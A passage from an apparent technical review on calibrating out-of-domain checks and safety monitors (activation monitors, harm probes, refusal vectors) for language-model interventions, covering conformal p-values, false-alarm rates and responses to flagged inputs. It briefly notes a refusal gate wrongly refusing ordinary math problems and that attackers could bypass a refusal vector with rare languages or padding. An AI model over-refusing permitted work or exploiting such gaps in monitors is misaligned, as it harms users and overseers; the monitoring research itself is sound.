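The detectors caught the faulty rule on arithmetic but mostly missed it on sentiment, even though both models had learned to follow it there. The low score for Llama on city populations is harder to interpret. For Alice-like names, the correct answer was "true" on all the easy questions and on none of the hard ones, so the hard questions differed from the easy ones in a second, unintended way. The detectors for Mistral still worked well, and the paper does not establish why those for Llama didn't.

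Replacing Mahalanobis distance with local outlier factor, a density method that compares each point with its neighbours, made little difference. The two methods' results had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. Johnston and colleagues also tried a simplified version of relative Mahalanobis distance, which *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as the standard remedy for near shifts, but dropped it because it did worse than ordinary Mahalanobis distance in early tests.

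Attribution estimates how much each attention head affects the answer. Detectors based on it were less closely related to Mahalanobis distance (0.60). They sometimes did modestly better than chance where distance failed completely, but simply combining the two didn't improve the results.

Unlabelled prompts from the test set helped more. One detector found the direction in which these prompts varied most compared with the trusted ones, and gave it extra weight. It averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. This partly answers the irrelevant-feature objection, because an operator who stores users' prompts can use them to choose directions without labelling them, although this can't protect the first users to send a new kind of prompt.

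Johnston and colleagues also separated the questions that the faulty rule got wrong from those it happened to get right. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.790 on the first group and 0.828 on the second for Mistral, and 0.712 and 0.750 for Llama. The detector therefore recognised Bob-like prompts at least as well when the faulty rule gave the right answer. An operator who wants only to catch wrong answers would consider those alarms false, but they are useful to an operator who wants to know that the model has stopped using the reasoning it was tested on.

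## Where should the threshold be set, and what should happen beyond it?

AUROC compares detectors without fixing a threshold, but an operator has to choose one. A good AUROC doesn't ensure that a usable threshold exists. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), an activation monitor for AI agents had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. An operator also has to decide what to do with flagged inputs.

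### Calibrating on a reference set

The chemists' warning limit is a convention that does not guarantee any particular false-alarm rate, and a chi-square percentile assumes a bell curve. Both problems can be avoided with a reference set of in-domain examples that the developer did not use to fit the intervention or build the check. The developer runs these examples through the model in the same prompt format as users' requests and scores them at the same layer and token position. COBRAS's nearest-neighbour gate was so sensitive to its percentile because its limit came from a different token position.

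A new input's score then becomes a conformal *p*-value:

*p* = (1 + number of reference scores at least as extreme) / (*n* + 1)

Here *n* is the number of reference examples. Suppose a developer has 199 reference questions, and five of them are at least as far from the fitting data as a new prompt. Then *p* = (5 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.03, and an operator who flags every prompt with *p* ≤ 0.05 would flag this one.

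If the prompt comes from the same distribution as the reference questions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 ranks. Whatever the shape of that distribution, the score has a 5% chance of being among the ten most extreme, so the operator will flag at most 5% of in-domain inputs on average. With *n* reference examples, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so a 5% limit requires at least 19 examples and a 1% limit at least 99.

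The guarantee covers only false alarms. A check that gave every input a random score would satisfy it while catching only 5% of out-of-domain inputs. The guarantee also doesn't mean that the intervention works on the inputs that pass. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) aims to guarantee a rate of correct answers among the questions the model answers, which is closer to what operators want, but this calibration requires labelled answers.

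### How many reference examples are enough?

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the reference sets a developer might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that a developer with an unlucky set can get too many false alarms on every later batch. With 200 reference examples, the true false-alarm rate has a 95% chance of being between about 2.4% and 8.4%. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) reports almost the same range for a watermark detector, from 2.4% to 8.6% over 20 random splits of the data.

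Gao uses a stricter rule, requiring 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is within the limit. For a 5% limit, this takes at least 59 independent examples, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. With 100 examples, the threshold must be the second-highest reference score, whereas the average guarantee allows the fifth-highest. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent examples, too few even for a 10% limit, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao reports this as an abstention, not as a false-alarm rate of zero.

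### Matching the reference set to real use

Setting a threshold on more reference examples doesn't help if users write differently from the people who wrote the examples. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds for detectors of malicious prompts on a curated collection of harmless instructions, aiming for 5% false alarms. On real users' harmless prompts, one detector's false-alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. Calibrating on an equally small sample of real prompts gave a lower rate, so the size of the reference set wasn't the cause. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a threshold raised no alarms on 192 calibration replies. When the request templates and source formats changed, it flagged 7.8% of one model's legitimate replies and 35.9% of another's.

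*SpecGuard* (2026) recommends calibrating a backdoor detector on real traffic. The same method suits a harm probe, whose threshold should reflect harmless prompts of every kind. But calibrating a domain check on everything users send can defeat its purpose. If a fifth of that traffic is math word problems, the threshold will rise until the check accepts most of them. The reference set for a truthfulness vector should contain trivia questions in real users' wording, and leave out any kind of question on which the developer hasn't shown that the vector works.

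Some serving settings matter more than others. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, varied the batch size and numerical precision of three models. This changed 0.076% of the probes' verdicts at the last prompt token. At the 20th generated token it changed 2.8%, mostly because rounding differences had led the model to write different text. Nearest-neighbour checks are more sensitive. Changing the batch size in a common 16-bit format replaced about 3% of an activation's ten nearest neighbours even at the prompt. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found that changing the quantization or temperature after calibration can break conformal guarantees about a model's answers. The developer should recompute the reference scores after such a change, as after a model update.

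A new threshold can't fix a probe that ranks harmful and harmless requests poorly. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), probes had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on their original kind of data, but 0.701 to 0.860 on closely matched harmful and harmless requests. At the old thresholds, they flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless requests. With new thresholds chosen from labelled matched pairs, the error was still 23% to 33%.

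*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) concludes that its probe's direction carries over to new domains but its threshold doesn't. It reports false-alarm rates of 77% to 94% with a fixed threshold that catches 95% of violations. But the direction's average AUROC on unseen datasets was only 0.728. If the scores follow bell curves, that implies about 78% false alarms at 95% detection even with the best possible threshold, so a large part of the problem is probably that the direction doesn't rank violations reliably above compliant cases.

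### Conformal methods for shifted domains

If an operator knows which new domain users have moved into, some conformal methods can partly restore a guarantee there. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied one to multiple-choice questions in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*. For each question, the method returns a set of answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. They tested 16 language models, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. With standard calibration, every model fell below 90% on some pairs, and several did so on more than half.

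Their method trains a classifier to distinguish prompts in the old subject from prompts in the new one, then gives more weight to the calibration questions that look most like the new subject. This raised the median coverage for every model, at the cost of modestly larger answer sets. If the weights are *w*ᵢ, the effective number of calibration questions is

*n*(effective) = (sum of *w*ᵢ)² / (sum of *w*ᵢ²)

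The effective sample size is 400 when 400 questions have equal weight. If ten questions share all the weight equally, it is 10, and the method has to return larger sets to be safe.

The method needs unlabelled prompts from the new domain and an embedding that places similar prompts close together. It also assumes that the model's errors follow a similar pattern on nearby prompts, which nobody can confirm without labels. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) covers changes in the mix of groups, but one of its guarantees assumes a classifier that gives well-calibrated probabilities that an input belongs to each group.

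These methods can keep a probe's error rate under control in a known new domain. They don't suit a novelty score, because reweighting a distance check towards word problems would raise its threshold until it accepted 95% of them.

### Most alarms can be false

Suppose 1% of 1,000,000 requests are outside the domain, and a check detects 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It catches 8,000 of the 10,000 outside requests and misses the other 2,000. It also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 inside requests, so only 14% of the 57,500 flagged requests are outside the domain. The table shows how these figures change with the false-alarm rate and the share of requests that are outside, keeping detection at 80%.

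| False-alarm rate | Requests outside | Flagged | Flagged requests truly outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 57,500 | 14% |
| 1% | 1% | 17,900 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 8,990 | 89% |
| 5% | 20% | 200,000 | 80% |

In practice, a stricter threshold would also lower detection, so the middle rows are optimistic.

An operator who processes requests in batches can limit the share of flags that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the *m* *p*-values, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest is at most *kq*/*m*, and flags the inputs with the *k* smallest *p*-values. Here *q* is the tolerable share of false flags. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure keeps the share within *q* on average for conformal *p*-values, even though they all depend on the same reference set.

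But this procedure needs a large reference set. If 8,000 of the million requests stand out clearly and *q* is 10%, the cut-off is about 0.0009, and a *p*-value that low requires more than 1,100 reference examples. With 400, the smallest possible *p*-value is about 0.0025, so the procedure would flag nothing.

### Checking many tokens or layers

Running more checks raises the chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *m* checks is 1 − 0.95^*m*. Gao gives 22.6% for five checks, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for 20. Neighbouring tokens and layers have similar activations, so their alarms tend to coincide and the real chance is probably lower. Without knowing how much they coincide, an operator can only say that the chance for 20 checks is between 5% and 100%.

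The best remedy is to calibrate on whatever unit the operator will act on. For a conversation, the developer takes the highest token score in each reference conversation and sets the threshold from those maxima. The reference conversations should be about as long as real ones, because longer conversations tend to have higher maxima. Before combining layers, the developer has to convert their scores to a common scale, such as percentiles. Alternatively, the operator can divide the 5% limit among 20 checks, but each check then has a limit of 0.25% and requires at least 399 reference examples.

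Using maxima doesn't protect against a shift between calibration and test data. Gao used maxima for agent tasks with ten attempts each, aiming for at most 10% false alarms, but got 18.7% to 20.0% on the test tasks. For the activation monitor, a result that bad would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time, so the test tasks probably differed from the calibration tasks.

### Choosing a response

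When an input is flagged, an operator can weaken or switch off the intervention, fall back on another signal, refuse the request, or send it to a person for review. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) notes that special handling is usually expensive, so the share of inputs that need it largely determines the running cost. In the example above, refusing flagged requests would turn away 49,500 ordinary ones. Reviewing all 57,500 flagged requests at two minutes each would take about 1,900 hours.

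The right default depends on what happens without the intervention.

| Intervention | Default on an unfamiliar input | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Style vector | Switch off | The user gets the model's ordinary style |
| Truthfulness vector | Weaken or switch off | The model can still answer normally |
| Uncertainty probe | Use another signal | The fallback has to work on the same inputs, which Hybrid Back-Off's did not for long answers |
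| Refusal vector | Keep on and add a second check | Switching it off removes protection |
| Harm probe | Ignore a low score and use another monitor | A low score is weak evidence of safety here |
| Task fine-tune | Use the original model | This is safe only if the fine-tune added no safety training |

Switching off a refusal vector on unfamiliar inputs would also let attackers easily bypass it by writing a harmful request in a rare language or surrounding it with unrelated text. But leaving the vector on can make models refuse harmless requests, as happened when a refusal gate misfired on ordinary math problems. A second monitor, such as a language model that reads the request, can decide the flagged cases, and a person can review those where a mistake would be serious.

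If a steering vector is safe to switch off, the threshold should depend partly on the base rates. The check in the example switches off steering for 49,500 requests inside the valid domain to protect 8,000 outside it. This is worthwhile only if steering harms an outside request at least 6.2 times as much as it helps an inside one.

In the COBRAS experiments, ordinary steering raised the truthfulness score by 18 points and lowered math accuracy by 33, so the harm was only 1.8 times the benefit. At those rates, the check would lose about 8,900 truthful answers to trivia questions and save about 2,600 correct solutions to math problems. With 1% false alarms and the same detection rate, it would lose about 1,800 answers and still save 2,600 solutions, so the stricter threshold would be worthwhile. This comparison treats a truthful answer and a correct solution as equally valuable, and an operator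 may well disagree.

### A validation protocol

To find out whether a check predicts failure, a developer needs labelled inputs that become gradually less like the fitting data. For the truthfulness vector, these could be held-out trivia, trivia from another quiz, bare sums and word problems. The developer should also vary format separately from topic, for example by adding worked examples or typing errors to the same trivia questions, and then run every input with and without the vector. Some kinds of shift should be used only for the final test, not for choosing the threshold, because users will send kinds of input that nobody anticipated.

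The developer then plots error against the score by sorting the labelled inputs by score, dividing them into groups of equal size, and calculating the failure rate in each. Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues (2017), in *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*, describe three ways to set a threshold: by the overall accuracy of the accepted predictions, by a percentile of the training scores, or by the highest acceptable error rate at any given score. The last connects the threshold most directly to the "stated reliability" in the definition of a domain. If the plot is flat, the score doesn't predict failure and no threshold will help. The developer should also make the plot within each kind of input, to check that the score does more than identify word problems. Failure rates measured on small groups are imprecise. With 100 inputs and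 a true failure rate of 10%, the measured rate can easily be off by six points.

The developer should then compare the check with the intervention's own confidence, which requires no extra work for a probe. Klingspohn and colleagues tested six types of classifier on ten chemical datasets. For every type, each confidence measure had a better average rank than any novelty measure. For a random forest predicting mutations, the AUROC was 0.87 with the forest's own probabilities and 0.81 with the best novelty measure. Some chemists use only confidence. *Machine Learning Modeling for ABC Transporter Efflux and Inhibition*, for example, treats any predicted probability between 0.4 and 0.6 as out of domain. But Klingspohn and colleagues, like Khurshid and colleagues, drew their training and test cases from the same datasets, so a developer should repeat the comparison at each degree of shift.

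A risk–coverage curve plots, for each threshold, the share of inputs that the check accepts (coverage) against the failure rate among them (selective risk). Suppose an intervention fails on 200 of 1,000 inputs, and the check rejects 300 inputs, including 120 of the failures. Coverage is 70%, and selective risk falls from 20% to 80/700, or 11.4%. Rejecting inputs at random would leave the risk at 20% on average, so a useless check gives a flat line (*When should we trust the annotation?*, 2026).

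*Skin Doctor*, a set of models that predict whether molecules cause skin allergies, shows how many inputs a strict threshold can exclude. For one model, requiring high similarity to the five nearest training molecules raised the Matthews correlation coefficient from 0.41 to 0.59 but kept only 28% of the test molecules. A looser cut-off removed about 3% of them. Predictions for those molecules were very poor, but removing them barely improved the overall result.

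A developer should compare checks on the same intervention, because a more accurate intervention has a lower curve even if the check is no better (*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, 2022). *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that the area usually used to summarise the curve can also mislead, because it gives too much weight to failures among the most confident predictions. The paper's alternative curve shows accepted failures as a share of all inputs, not just the accepted ones, which gives 80/1,000, or 8%, in the example. Using the area under that curve substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of the paper's six datasets.

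Neither curve shows what happens to the rejected inputs, which still need an answer. If the fallback fails on 90 of the 300, the whole system fails on 170 inputs, down from 200 without the check. If the fallback fails on 130, the total rises to 210, which is worse than having no check.
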